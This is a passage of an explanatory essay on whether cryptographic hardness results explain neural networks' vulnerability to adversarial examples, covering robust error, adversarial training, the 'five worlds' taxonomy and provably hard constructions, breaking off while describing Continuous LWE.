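# Do cryptographic hardness results explain why real neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples?

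## Adversarial examples and five possible explanations for them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as a spam filter or a neural network that labels photographs. Engineers working on spam and malware detection encountered adversarial examples in the early 2000s, and since 2013 researchers have found them for many image networks. They still disagree about the cause. One possible explanation, which theorists proposed in 2018 and which draws on cryptography, is that classifiers that resist small changes exist, and the training data may even contain enough information to identify one, but no computer could find it in a reasonable time.

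The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the original photograph to GoogLeNet, an image classifier built at Google, which labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They raised or lowered the image's pixel values by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

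The direction of each tiny shift does the damage. For every number in the image, Goodfellow and colleagues computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's loss J, the measure of error that training reduces, and shifted it that way:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y the correct label, θ the network's weights, ε the size of the step and η the resulting change. Calculating η takes about as much computation as one step of ordinary training. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that changes like this are easy to compute but rarely turn up by chance, because random shifts mostly cancel, while shifts that all push the same way add up.

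### Robust error, norms and adversarial training

Let D be the distribution from which inputs come, f(X) the true label of an input X, and h the classifier. The ordinary error of h is the probability that h(X) differs from f(X). Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, write the robust error as

Pr over X from D [ there is a z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε and h(X + z) ≠ f(X + z) ]

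ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make. An input counts as an error if even one z within the budget causes h to err. When ε = 0, the formula gives the ordinary error. Benchmarks use budgets small enough that the true label should not change, so testers compare the classifier's answer with the original label. Robust accuracy is then the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right under every change within the budget.

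The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. CIFAR-10, the dataset used in most of this research, contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values, or 3,072 numbers, scaled from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest shift in any single number. Under the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker may shift every number by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, so a larger shift in one number leaves less room to shift the others. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 permits a shift of half the range in one number, or of a little over two brightness steps in all of them. Shifting every number by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. Robust accuracies under different norms or budgets are therefore not comparable.

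Nobody can try every z, and for common networks an exact check of a single input is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. This is the difficulty of checking an existing network, whereas the dispute over adversarial examples concerns the difficulty of finding a robust one. Researchers instead bound the true robust accuracy from above and below. Strong attacks give an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where they failed; the standard test, AutoAttack, combines four attack methods. Certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs for which there is a proof of correctness within the budget, gives a lower bound. One way to get such proofs is to build a network whose vector of class scores can never move further than the input does, measured in ℓ2. If the correct class then leads every other by more than √2 · ε, no change within the budget can change the answer.

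Adversarial training, the standard method for gaining robustness, puts the attacker inside the training loop. Its goal is a min–max problem:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖z‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + z, y) ]

At each step the program attacks the current training images, then adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the attacked versions. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early form that weighted the loss on clean and attacked images equally. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the error rate on digits attacked with their gradient-sign method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The method does not guarantee robustness, because any practical attack finds only an approximate maximum of the loss. As Brau and colleagues note, the training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the true worst case may be higher.

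### The size of the gap

In 2018, according to Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, the best defence on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy below 50% against ℓ∞ changes on the order of 0.01, while the best ordinary networks had an accuracy above 95%. The gap has since narrowed, as researchers trained larger networks on far more images, but it remains wide. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the public leaderboard RobustBench and found that the highest robust accuracy was 75.28% against changes of up to 8/255. The top model, from 2024, classifies 93.6% of unattacked images correctly, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) reports a robust accuracy of 74.32% under AutoAttack for a smaller network that adds noise to each image and filters it before classifying.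 The network's accuracy was 73.00% under a more computationally demanding variant of AutoAttack designed for randomised defences.

So the best model still misclassifies about one in four CIFAR-10 images under attack. Robust accuracy appears to be lower on harder datasets. Across the adversarially trained models in Bunzel's survey, it averaged 32% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 47% on the large photo collection ImageNet, where attacks had only half the perturbation budget.

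Any explanation has to account for both how often networks fail on attacked images and how often they succeed. They seem to fail far more often than people, whose accuracy on these images is around 90% by one estimate that Stalder and colleagues cite. But the networks' 75% accuracy is still far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

### Too little data or too little computing

Learning can fail for lack of examples or for lack of computing time, and the debate depends on distinguishing the two. The sample complexity of a task is the number of training examples needed to reach a stated accuracy, whatever the running time. A learner faces a statistical limit when it has so few examples that several incompatible classifiers fit them equally well, and no amount of computing can determine which is right. Under a computational limit, the examples suffice in principle, and searching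 through all candidate classifiers would find a good one, but the search would take far too long and no shortcut exists.

In this literature, "efficient" nearly always means running in polynomial time, so that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, more steps than any computer will carry out.

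Cryptography provides tools for arguing that no efficient algorithm can solve a problem. Two sources of random strings are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient test can tell them apart. This means that for every polynomial-time test T, the probability that T outputs 1 differs between the two sources by a negligible amount, which falls below 1/nᶜ for every fixed c once n is large enough. The sources may still be very different. A pseudorandom generator, for example, stretches a short random seed into a longer string, say 100 bits into 200. It can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, a tiny fraction, so someone with unlimited time could try every seed and recognise its output almost without error. If the generator is secure, nobody with limited time can do noticeably better than guess. A classifier that sorts inputs into two classes is also a test, so if the classes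 are indistinguishable, no efficient classifier can do noticeably better than guess at random.

Pseudorandom generators are in turn built from one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate, since recovering the primes from the product appears to take very long. Nobody has proved that any function is one-way, and a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem. Cryptographers assume that such functions exist, and call the assumption minimal because most of cryptography would be impossible without them.

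### The five worlds

In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) sort the possible explanations for adversarial examples into five "worlds". In each, an ordinary, non-robust classifier is assumed to be easy to learn.

1. No robust classifier exists. The classes lie so close together that every classifier has adversarial examples near most inputs. Some mathematical models of data have this property, but people appear to classify photographs robustly, which counts against it for images.
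2. A robust classifier exists as a mathematical function, but no efficient program computes it. Even someone who knew exactly which function was wanted could not use it.
3. An efficient robust classifier exists, but learning it takes too many examples. The limit is statistical.
4. An efficient robust classifier exists and a moderate number of examples determines it, but finding it from those examples is intractable. The limit is computational.
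5. An efficient robust classifier exists, and an efficient algorithm could learn it from a moderate number of examples. Researchers have simply not discovered the algorithm yet.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn named four possibilities in May 2018. Their hypotheses 1, 2, 3 and 4 correspond to worlds 1, 3, 4 and 5. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, November 2018) added world 2, the possibility that a robust classifier exists, and is perhaps even known, but is intractable to compute. The renumbering causes some confusion, because "hypothesis 3" in the early papers is world 4 in the later ones.

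Degwekar and colleagues warn that the division is coarse. It uses polynomial time to mean "feasible" and a single high accuracy to mean "success", whereas people working on real projects trade data, computing time and accuracy against one another. Worlds 4 and 5 are also hard to tell apart, because good algorithms are missing in both. Only a proof of hardness or the discovery of an algorithm would show which one we are in.

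### Two positions and three claims

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn cautiously favoured world 4. They thought that adversarial examples probably do not result from missing information, and may be an unavoidable by-product of the limits on what learning algorithms can compute. Two theorems support this view. The first shows that, for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, an algorithm with unlimited time can find one from relatively few examples, which is an argument against world 3. The second constructs an artificial task that is easy to learn in the ordinary sense, but that no efficient algorithm in the statistical query model can learn robustly. Many standard training methods fit this model, in which an algorithm receives only approximate averages over the data and never single examples.

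The main rival view places real data in world 3. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) conclude that robust performance depends mainly on the amount of training data. They too begin with an artificial family of tasks in which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but any learner needs a number of examples exponential in the dimension of the data to become robust. In their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, larger training sets reliably gave more robust networks. Their theorem does not contradict the result that few examples suffice, because that result assumes a limit on how many different distributions the data might have come from, and Prach and Lampert's family is far too large to satisfy it. The two camps disagree about whether this assumption suits photographs.

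People often conflate three claims: that a task can be computationally hard to learn robustly, that real tasks such as labelling photographs resemble such a task, and that this resemblance is why real networks fail.

A proof can show that a hard task exists, usually under some hardness assumption, but not that classifying photographs resembles that task. Degwekar and colleagues, who built several hard tasks themselves, would find it very surprising if natural image classification contained cryptography, and they lean towards world 5 for natural data. Polynomial-time hardness is also difficult to apply to a dataset like CIFAR-10, because it describes how the computation needed for learning grows with input length, and every CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers.

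Showing that computational hardness causes the vulnerability of real networks requires further evidence. Even if images contain a computationally hard component, today's networks could fail for a simpler reason, such as too few examples or a poor training method, before the hardness made any difference. In their first paper, Bubeck and colleagues proved that there is a task that is hard in the statistical query model, but they hedged their broader claims with "could" and "may". Prach and Lampert also have to generalize from an artificial family to real photographs. Their experiments narrow that gap but do not close it, because extra data can also make a computation easier. A rise in robust accuracy with more examples therefore does not by itself prove that the limit was statistical.

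## Artificial tasks that are provably hard to learn robustly

To show that robust learning can run into a computational limit, theorists need a hard distribution, which is a source of data constructed so that no efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier for it. Constructing one is difficult because an ordinary learner must still succeed, a robust classifier must exist, and a moderate number of examples must contain enough information to identify that classifier. Between May 2018 and September 2019, three groups published tasks of this kind. Some of their proofs apply only to algorithms of a certain type, and most of the others depend on an unproved assumption about what computers cannot do quickly.

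### Learning from averages

In May 2018, Bubeck and colleagues considered only algorithms in the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. In this model, an algorithm submits queries instead of seeing individual examples. Each query is a function h that gives every possible input a number between 0 and 1, and the answer is the average of h over each class, accurate to within some error τ. For photographs of cats and dogs, h could be the brightness of one pixel, and the answer would be that pixel's approximate average brightness in the cat pictures and in the dog pictures.

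Gradient descent, for instance, can work in the statistical query model, where an algorithm sees only approximate averages over the data, because it adjusts a network's weights using an average over the training examples. Roughly T/τ² real examples are enough to replace T queries with error τ, so a single query with an error of 0.01 corresponds to about 10,000 examples. Theorists like this model because they can prove lower bounds in it without assuming anything about cryptography.

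The drawback of the statistical query model is that it excludes some algorithms. A nearest-neighbour classifier compares each new input with individual stored examples, and Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, also works on individual examples, so a lower bound on statistical queries does not apply to either.

### Two classes that look like Gaussian noise

Bubeck and colleagues designed their task to exploit the reliance on averages. The r-th moment of a distribution is the average of tʳ, where t is a value drawn from it. The first moment is the mean, and the second measures spread. Two distributions can share many moments and still produce values that are easy to tell apart.

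For example, suppose that class A produces −1 or +1, each with probability 1/2, and class B produces −√3, 0 or +√3, with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Both have mean 0, second moment 1 and third moment 0, like the standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The classes first differ in the fourth moment, which is 1 for class A and 3 for class B. Yet values from different classes are always at least about 0.73 apart, so anyone who sees the values can sort them without error.

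These points and weights come from Gauss–Hermite quadrature, a method for replacing an integral over a Gaussian distribution with a weighted sum over a few points. With j points, it matches the first 2j − 1 moments of the Gaussian. Bubeck and colleagues gave one class m points and the other m + 1, so that both match at least the first m moments, and they added Gaussian noise of variance about 1/m² to every point. The two sets of points interleave, and the gap between them shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m. With the noise, either class can produce any value, but nearly all of its values lie close to its own points.

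The next step is to hide these distributions in a space of d dimensions. The designer secretly picks k perpendicular directions. An input's coordinate along each of these directions is drawn from its class's distribution, and its coordinates along the other d − k directions are Gaussian noise. Someone who knows the secret directions can classify an input by checking which class's points its coordinates along them lie near.

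This classifier is robust because small gaps in many hidden directions add up to a large distance between the classes. For almost every input, at least 90% of the k hidden coordinates lie near the points of the correct class. Two such inputs from opposite classes therefore differ by at least about 1/√m in at least 80% of the hidden directions. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance between them is at least of order √(k/m), and an attacker who moves an input by less than half that distance cannot move it into the other class. The construction needs many hidden directions because a single one would give a separation of only 1/√m.

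Finding the directions is hard for an algorithm that sees only averages. A high-dimensional space contains exponentially many k-dimensional subspaces that are almost perpendicular to one another, and the designer could have chosen any of them. For any fixed query, the correct answer is within the permitted error τ of the answer for pure Gaussian noise for all but a tiny fraction of these subspaces. Each answer that fits pure noise therefore eliminates only a tiny fraction of the candidates. Bubeck and colleagues proved that an algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in some power of d, even if the answers are exponentially precise, which is more precision than any dataset of polynomial size could supply.

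In the task described so far, ordinary learning is as hard as robust learning. Bubeck and colleagues made ordinary learning easy by adding one label-revealing coordinate to the front of every input. This coordinate is 0 for one class and a small value ρ for the other. A linear classifier that uses only this coordinate is always right, and standard methods such as logistic regression find it quickly. But an attacker whose budget exceeds ρ can set the coordinate to the same value for both classes, which leaves only the original hard task. A robust classifier has to ignore the added coordinate and use the hidden directions.

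The clue can also be spread across the whole input. To get the same result for the ℓ∞ norm, Bubeck and colleagues replaced each coordinate with a sum of all the coordinates, using a different pattern of plus and minus signs for each sum. This turns the clue into a shift of size ρ in every coordinate, too small to notice in any one of them.

The theorem has two weaknesses. First, the perturbations are small compared with the inputs. The robust classifier tolerates changes up to a large constant, or at most slightly less than order √(log d), whereas a typical input has a length of about √d. For d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, √(log d) is about 2.8 and √d is about 55. Second, the theorem applies only to algorithms that use statistical queries. Bubeck and colleagues believed that their task is hard for every efficient algorithm, but could not prove it. They pointed out that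 the only problems then known to have a fast algorithm despite needing exponentially many statistical queries involved exact linear equations over finite number systems, which their task does not. The hardness also depends on using inputs that only look Gaussian. When the inputs really are Gaussian and few of them lie near the boundary between labels, *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns a robust classifier in nearly the time that ordinary learning takes.

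### A random-number generator with a secret key

In November 2018, Bubeck and colleagues used cryptography to address both weaknesses. They started from a pseudorandom generator that stretches n/2 random bits into n. One class consists of the generator's outputs, and the other consists of truly random n-bit strings. If the generator is secure, no efficient algorithm can tell the classes apart.

A robust classifier still exists because the outputs are rare. There are at most 2^(n/2) of them, and each has at most about 2^(0.47n) strings within n/10 flipped bits. Together, these strings make up at most a fraction 2^(−0.03n) of all strings, or about one in a billion when n = 1,000. A program with unlimited time could therefore list every output and check whether the input is near one. It would almost always be right, even if an attacker had flipped nearly 5% of the bits. Bubeck and colleagues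 call a classifier maximally robust if, like this one, it tolerates changes comparable in size to the inputs.

But this classifier is far too slow to use, which puts the task in world 2. To reach world 4, where an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to find, Bubeck and colleagues needed a generator with a trapdoor, secret information that makes its outputs easy to recognise. They used the Blum–Blum–Shub generator. Whoever sets it up multiplies two large primes p and q, both of which leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, to get N. The generator starts from a random number, squares it repeatedly modulo N, and outputs one bit for each result, such as whether it is odd or even. In the form used here, it also outputs the last number in full.

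With p = 7 and q = 11, N is 77. Starting from 3, repeated squaring modulo 77 gives 9, 4, 16 and 25. The generator outputs 1, 0, 0, because 9 is odd and 4 and 16 are even, followed by the number 25 itself. Anyone who knows the factors 7 and 11 can run the sequence backwards. The number 25 has four square roots modulo 77, but only one of them, 16, is itself a square modulo 77. The same step leads from 16 to 4 and from 4 to 9, and these numbers can then be checked against the output bits. A long random string almost never passes this check, because each bit has only a 50% chance of matching.

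When N has hundreds of digits, nobody knows how to take square roots modulo N without knowing its factors. The proof relies on the quadratic residuosity assumption, which states that no efficient algorithm can tell squares modulo N from certain non-squares that resemble them. Anyone who could factor N could easily tell them apart, so the task is hard only as long as factoring is. However, the factors can be written in about as many bits as N itself, and a number of examples proportional to that length is enough in principle to determine them. Each example also starts with a bit that gives its label, which makes the task easy to learn when robustness to attacks is not required. Bubeck and colleagues presented both this task and the one with hidden directions in their 2019 paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

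Degwekar and colleagues then found a gap in the argument. The slow classifier, which lists all the outputs, tolerates many flipped bits, but the fast one, which uses the factors, needs the last number intact. In the toy case, flipping one bit turns 25 into 24, which is not a square modulo 77, so the check fails. The fast classifier can undo a few flips by trying every possibility, but the number of possibilities grows quickly with the number of flips. In a string of 10,000 bits, there are 10,000 ways to flip one bit, about 50 million ways to flip two and nearly 10¹⁸ ways to flip five. The method is efficient only if the number of flips stays constant as the strings grow longer.

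It is an open problem in computational number theory whether knowing the factors would help anyone recognise outputs with more errors. Even the case in which the only error is a missing last number was unsolved. Bubeck and colleagues therefore had an example of world 4 only for very small perturbations. For larger ones, nobody knew whether an efficient robust classifier existed.

### Keyed functions and error-correcting codes

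Degwekar and colleagues closed the gap by encoding the data with an error-correcting code. The code adds redundancy, so a decoder can recover the original data even after an attacker flips some of the bits.

The hard part of their task is a pseudorandom function F_k. This is a function with a secret key k that turns a string x into a single bit. Anyone with the key can compute it quickly, but without the key no efficient algorithm can tell it from a function whose values come from coin tosses, even after seeing its values at many points of the algorithm's choice. Such functions exist if one-way functions do. The two classes are

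class 0: (0, Encode(x, F_k(x)))

class 1: (1, Encode(x, 1 − F_k(x)))

where x is a random string. After the label bit, inputs in class 0 contain the correct value of the function at x, and inputs in class 1 the wrong value.

In the smallest useful version, x has two bits, and the code repeats every bit five times. Each input has 16 bits: the label bit, two blocks for x and one block for the function bit. Suppose the key gives the function the values 1, 0, 1 and 1 at x = 00, 01, 10 and 11. Only eight inputs can then occur.

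| x | F_k(x) | Input in class 0 | Input in class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 00000 00000 11111 | 1 00000 00000 00000 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 00000 11111 00000 | 1 00000 11111 11111 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 11111 00000 11111 | 1 11111 00000 00000 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 11111 11111 11111 | 1 11111 11111 00000 |

An ordinary learning algorithm soon finds that the first bit always equals the class. The robust classifier ignores that bit and takes a majority vote in each block of five bits. Any two flips leave the votes unchanged, because even if both are in the same block, three of the five bits are still correct. Three flips in one block would change its vote.

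Suppose an attacker can flip two bits of the class 1 input for x = 10. The attacker sets the label bit to 0 and flips a bit in the last block, giving 0 11111 00000 00100. A classifier that reads the first bit wrongly outputs class 0. The robust classifier decodes the blocks as 1, 0 and 0, so x is 10 and the function bit is 0. It compares this bit with F_k(10), which is 1. The two differ, so it correctly outputs class 1.

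If the attacker always sets the first bit to 0, that bit carries no information, and only the keyed function connects an input to its class. With two-bit strings, a learner can still memorise this function. Each training example includes its class and its function bit, which together reveal F_k(x), so four examples with different x reveal the whole function.

The task becomes hard only as x grows. With 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ possible strings, so even after a million training examples, almost every new input has an x that the learner has never seen. Memorising no longer helps, and the learner has to work out the key. If the key also has 100 bits, somewhat more than 100 examples should contain enough information to identify it, because each example rules out about half of the wrong keys. But finding the key is computationally hard. The obvious way is to try 2¹⁰⁰ keys, and if the function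 is secure, no efficient method does noticeably better than guessing.

Repeating every bit five times protects against only two flips, however long the input is. Degwekar and colleagues therefore used an error-correcting code in which the length m of the encoded message is a fixed multiple of the original length and the decoder corrects any m/8 flips. The efficient robust classifier stays correct when an attacker changes up to an eighth of the encoded bits, but changing just one is enough to make every efficient learner no better than guessing. The construction works if any one-way function exists, which is a weaker assumption than the factoring-based task needs.

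In this task, setting the first bit to 0 defeats every classifier that an efficient algorithm could learn, whereas attacks on real networks usually compute a separate change for each network and each image. Degwekar and colleagues deliberately defined hardness so that an attacker can find the adversarial examples, since ones that nobody could find would be of little concern. By contrast, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, built a classifier with many adversarial examples that only an attacker with unlimited time could find.

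### A task whose data are easy to generate

The ordinary learner in these tasks only copies a label bit and learns nothing about how the rest of the input is generated. Degwekar and colleagues addressed this limitation with a second task, in which an efficient learner can learn the data distribution well enough to generate new examples but still cannot classify them robustly.

This task uses parity checks, each of which is a set of positions in a string of bits. A string passes a check if it has an even number of ones in those positions. The designer chooses 2n checks on strings of 8n bits. Class 0 consists of the strings that pass every check, and class 1 consists of the same strings with every bit flipped. No single bit reveals the label. Ordinary learning is easy because adding two class 0 strings bit by bit, modulo 2, gives another string in class 0. Gaussian elimination can therefore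 recover the whole class from somewhat more than 6n examples of it.

The learner can now work out the designer's checks and every combination of them. Nearly all of these combinations involve about half of the positions, which makes them useless under attack. If an attacker flips a few bits at random, each flipped bit has a roughly even chance of being in a given combination, so the result is about as likely to be wrong as right.

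The trapdoor is a set of n sparse checks that the designer has hidden among the combinations. Each check involves an odd number of positions, about √n/3, and each position appears in no more than about that many checks. For n = 900, the strings have 7,200 bits, each sparse check involves nine of them, and each bit appears in at most nine checks. Without an attack, a class 0 string passes all 900 checks. A class 1 string has had every bit flipped, so it fails all 900, because each check involves an odd number of bits. An attacker who flips 30 bits can change the results of at most 9 × 30 = 270 checks, so a class 0 string still passes at least 630 and a class 1 string still fails at least 630. Anyone who knows the sparse checks can therefore classify the string correctly by majority vote. At this size the task would be easy to break, but the same counting works for larger n.

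Finding the sparse checks is hard if learning parity with noise is hard. In that problem, a solver receives many sums of secret bits modulo 2, some of them incorrect, and must distinguish these sums from random bits. At the low noise level used here, cryptographers can build public-key encryption from the problem, so the assumption is stronger than the existence of one-way functions. The efficient classifier is less robust than the one for the keyed function. It tolerates about √n flipped bits, while a classifier with unlimited time could tolerate flips in a constant fraction of the bits.

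Degwekar and colleagues also made a version that uses integers modulo q instead of bits. The attacker may shift every number in the input a little, as under the ℓ∞ budgets that researchers use for images. The hardness result assumes that learning with errors is hard, a related assumption that underlies much of modern cryptography.

### When even the best efficient program fails

In all of these tasks except the one with the plain generator, anyone who knows the secret can classify robustly and quickly. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) removes that possibility and so gives an easily learned task in world 2. The input is (ε · g(z), z), where z is a random string of n bits and g(z) is the label. The first number reveals the label, but an attacker with budget ε can erase it. The classifier must then compute g from z.

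Nakkiran chose a function g that is hard on average, meaning that no program running in less than exponential time computes it noticeably better than a coin toss. This requires no unproved assumption, because there are so many functions on n bits, and so few short programs, that a function chosen at random very likely has this property. A robust classifier exists mathematically, since g has a definite value for every z, but nobody could run it in a reasonable time. The task in the joint paper with Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan replaces F_k with g in the keyed-function task and tolerates the same m/8 flips.

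With a random g, the data take a lot of computation to produce, because the designer has to compute g too. Degwekar and colleagues avoided this with a one-way permutation f, a one-way function that rearranges the strings of a given length. The designer picks x and publishes f(x) together with one bit b(x) that is hard to predict from f(x). The designer can compute both quickly from x, but the classifier would have to work out b(x) from f(x). This version again requires a cryptographic assumption.

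Nakkiran thought it unlikely that a function as hard as his g would occur in nature, and suggested a weaker reading in which g might be hard only for the classifiers people currently use, such as neural networks of a certain size. He gave an example that needs no hard function. Each label is +1 or −1, and each of n input numbers equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. Adding up the numbers predicts the label almost perfectly when n is large. With 100,000 numbers, the sum is typically about 2,000 in the right direction, with chance variations of around 300. But an attacker who may shift every number by 1/2 can change the sum by 50,000. Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier is vulnerable here, whereas a classifier that first rounds each number back to +1 or −1 is immune. A robust classifier is therefore easy to compute in this example, and the only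 obstacle is that the search was limited to classifiers that are too simple.

The parity-check tasks illustrate how increasing the attacker's budget can move a task into another world. When the attacker can flip about √n bits, an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to find. In a closely related task where the attacker can flip about a tenth of the bits, Degwekar and colleagues argue that no efficient robust classifier exists. Their argument assumes that no short trapdoor helps at that noise level, no matter how long it took to prepare.

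### Borrowing hardness from ordinary learning

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler construction. It starts with any family of labelling rules that is hard to learn in the ordinary sense, meaning that no efficient algorithm reliably finds an accurate classifier from examples. It then uses that family to construct a task that is trivial to learn in the ordinary sense but hard to learn robustly.

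Gourdeau and colleagues use a construction similar to the toy example. To protect against r flips, they repeat every bit of the original input 2r + 1 times and append the correct label as a last bit. An ordinary learner copies the last bit. A majority vote in each block of copies recovers the original input after any r flips, so someone who knows the labelling rule can classify robustly.

The hardness proof is a reduction, an argument that a solution to one problem would yield a solution to another. Suppose an efficient algorithm could learn the new task robustly against even one flip. Anyone could then use it to learn the original family of rules. They would take ordinary labelled examples, repeat the bits, append the labels and train the robust learner on the result. To classify a new input, they would repeat its bits and append a random bit in place of the unknown label. If that bit is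 wrong, the resulting input is one flip away from a legitimate one, so a robust classifier must still label it correctly. This would produce an accurate classifier for rules that no efficient algorithm can learn, which is a contradiction.

This requires only that some family of rules is hard to learn. If one-way functions exist, so do such families, but theorists believe the reverse does not hold, so the assumption is slightly weaker than the one behind the keyed-function task. If the original family remains hard for a learner who can ask for the label of any input, so does the robust version. The number of examples that would suffice with unlimited time depends on the size of the family and the desired accuracy, but not on r. With simple repetition, the attacker may change only about 1/(2n) of the bits, where n is the length of the original input. Better codes raise that fraction.

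### A hidden rule and a fragile clue

All the hard tasks combine a hidden rule with an easy clue that an attacker can erase.

| Task | Hidden rule | Fragile clue | Changes the robust classifier tolerates | Basis of the hardness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden directions | k secret directions | Extra coordinate, 0 or ρ | ℓ2 length up to a large constant | Proved, but only for statistical queries |
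| Blum–Blum–Shub | Factors of N | Label bit | A constant number of flips, if it must be efficient | Quadratic residuosity |
| Keyed function | Key k | Label bit | m/8 flips | One-way functions |
| Parity checks | Sparse checks | Exact parities | About √n flips in 8n bits | Learning parity with noise |
| Function hard on average | g itself | Label bit | m/8 flips, but no efficient classifier exists | Proved for a random g |
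| Repeated bits | A rule from a hard family | Label bit | r flips | A family that is hard to learn |

Nakkiran calls the clue an "easy but fragile" feature. A standard classifier can rely on it, but a robust one has to solve the underlying problem without it. In most of these tasks, the attack only removes the clue, so robust learning is as hard as ordinary learning would be without the label bit or extra coordinate. The parity-check task is the exception, because its unattacked data are easy to learn completely and the flipped bits themselves make classification hard.

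The clue also explains why a learner trained only for ordinary accuracy ends up vulnerable. It reaches a perfect score by using the clue, without learning the rule. Once an attack removes the clue, an efficient learner does little or no better than guessing in any of these tasks. Any such hardness in photographs would have to be milder, since the best networks still classify about three-quarters of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. Perhaps only some images depend on a rule that is hard to learn, while the rest have clues that survive the attack.

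## Whether the hardness assumptions behind these tasks still stand

Four of the six tasks are hard only if an unproved assumption holds, and in 2026 AI systems refuted or weakened several well-known assumptions of this kind. Showing that one of these four tasks is not hard in the sense the theorems use would require a polynomial-time algorithm for the underlying problem that runs on an ordinary, or "classical", computer. The theorems would still hold if someone found a faster algorithm that takes more than polynomial time, or a quantum algorithm, since engineers train neural networks on classical computers. As of early December 2026, nobody has published an accepted algorithm that meets these requirements for any of the problems, though some recent findings in cryptography remain secret.

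### Hidden directions and the limits of statistical queries

The hardness proof for the hidden-direction task covers only statistical-query algorithms, but Bubeck and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a fast algorithm of any other kind would be a remarkable breakthrough. In 2021, *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, by Zadik, Song, Wein and Bruna, and *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction*, by Diakonikolas and Kane, gave fast algorithms for closely related tasks. These algorithms recover a hidden direction in polynomial time when the data along it take exact or almost exact discrete values.

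Suppose that every example has a coordinate of exactly −1 or +1 along a hidden direction v, and Gaussian noise in all other directions. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation λ₁x₁ + … + λ_{d+1}x_{d+1} = 0, and anyone can compute the λs from the examples. Taking the coordinate along v gives λ₁b₁ + … + λ_{d+1}b_{d+1} = 0, where each b is the unknown −1 or +1. The unknown signs are therefore small whole numbers that make a weighted sum of the known λs equal zero. Lattice reduction, a method from 1982 for finding short vectors in a regular grid of points, can find such whole numbers quickly if the λs are precise enough. The signs then give linear equations that can be solved for v.

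This method fails when the noise along v is much larger than about 2⁻ᵈ. With noise, the correct signs no longer make the sum exactly zero, and some of the 2^(d+1) possible sign patterns come within about 2⁻ᵈ of zero by chance, so wrong patterns fit as well as the right one. For d = 3,072, 2⁻ᵈ is about 10⁻⁹²⁵. The 2018 construction adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1/m, where m is at most a small power of d, so the method does not apply to it.

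The lower bound also requires the same noise. Bubeck and colleagues measure the correlation between two possible distributions, with densities P₁ and P₂, relative to the Gaussian density P as ∫ P₁P₂/P − 1. For two different choices of hidden directions, this correlation is at most m^O(k) · d^(−Ω(m)), which is tiny for suitable k and m, so a query that detects one choice gives almost no information about the others. The calculation requires smooth densities whose ratio to the Gaussian stays bounded, but without the noise each class would consist of infinitely sharp spikes along the hidden directions.

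*Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang, 2020) gives the best evidence that noisy hidden directions are hard for every efficient algorithm. LWE stands for learning with errors, the problem of recovering a secret vector s from many random vectors a, each accompanied by the inner product ⟨a, s⟩ plus a small error, modulo q. In the continuous version, the solver receives Gaussian vectors y, each with a number

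z = γ⟨w, y⟩ + e modulo 1

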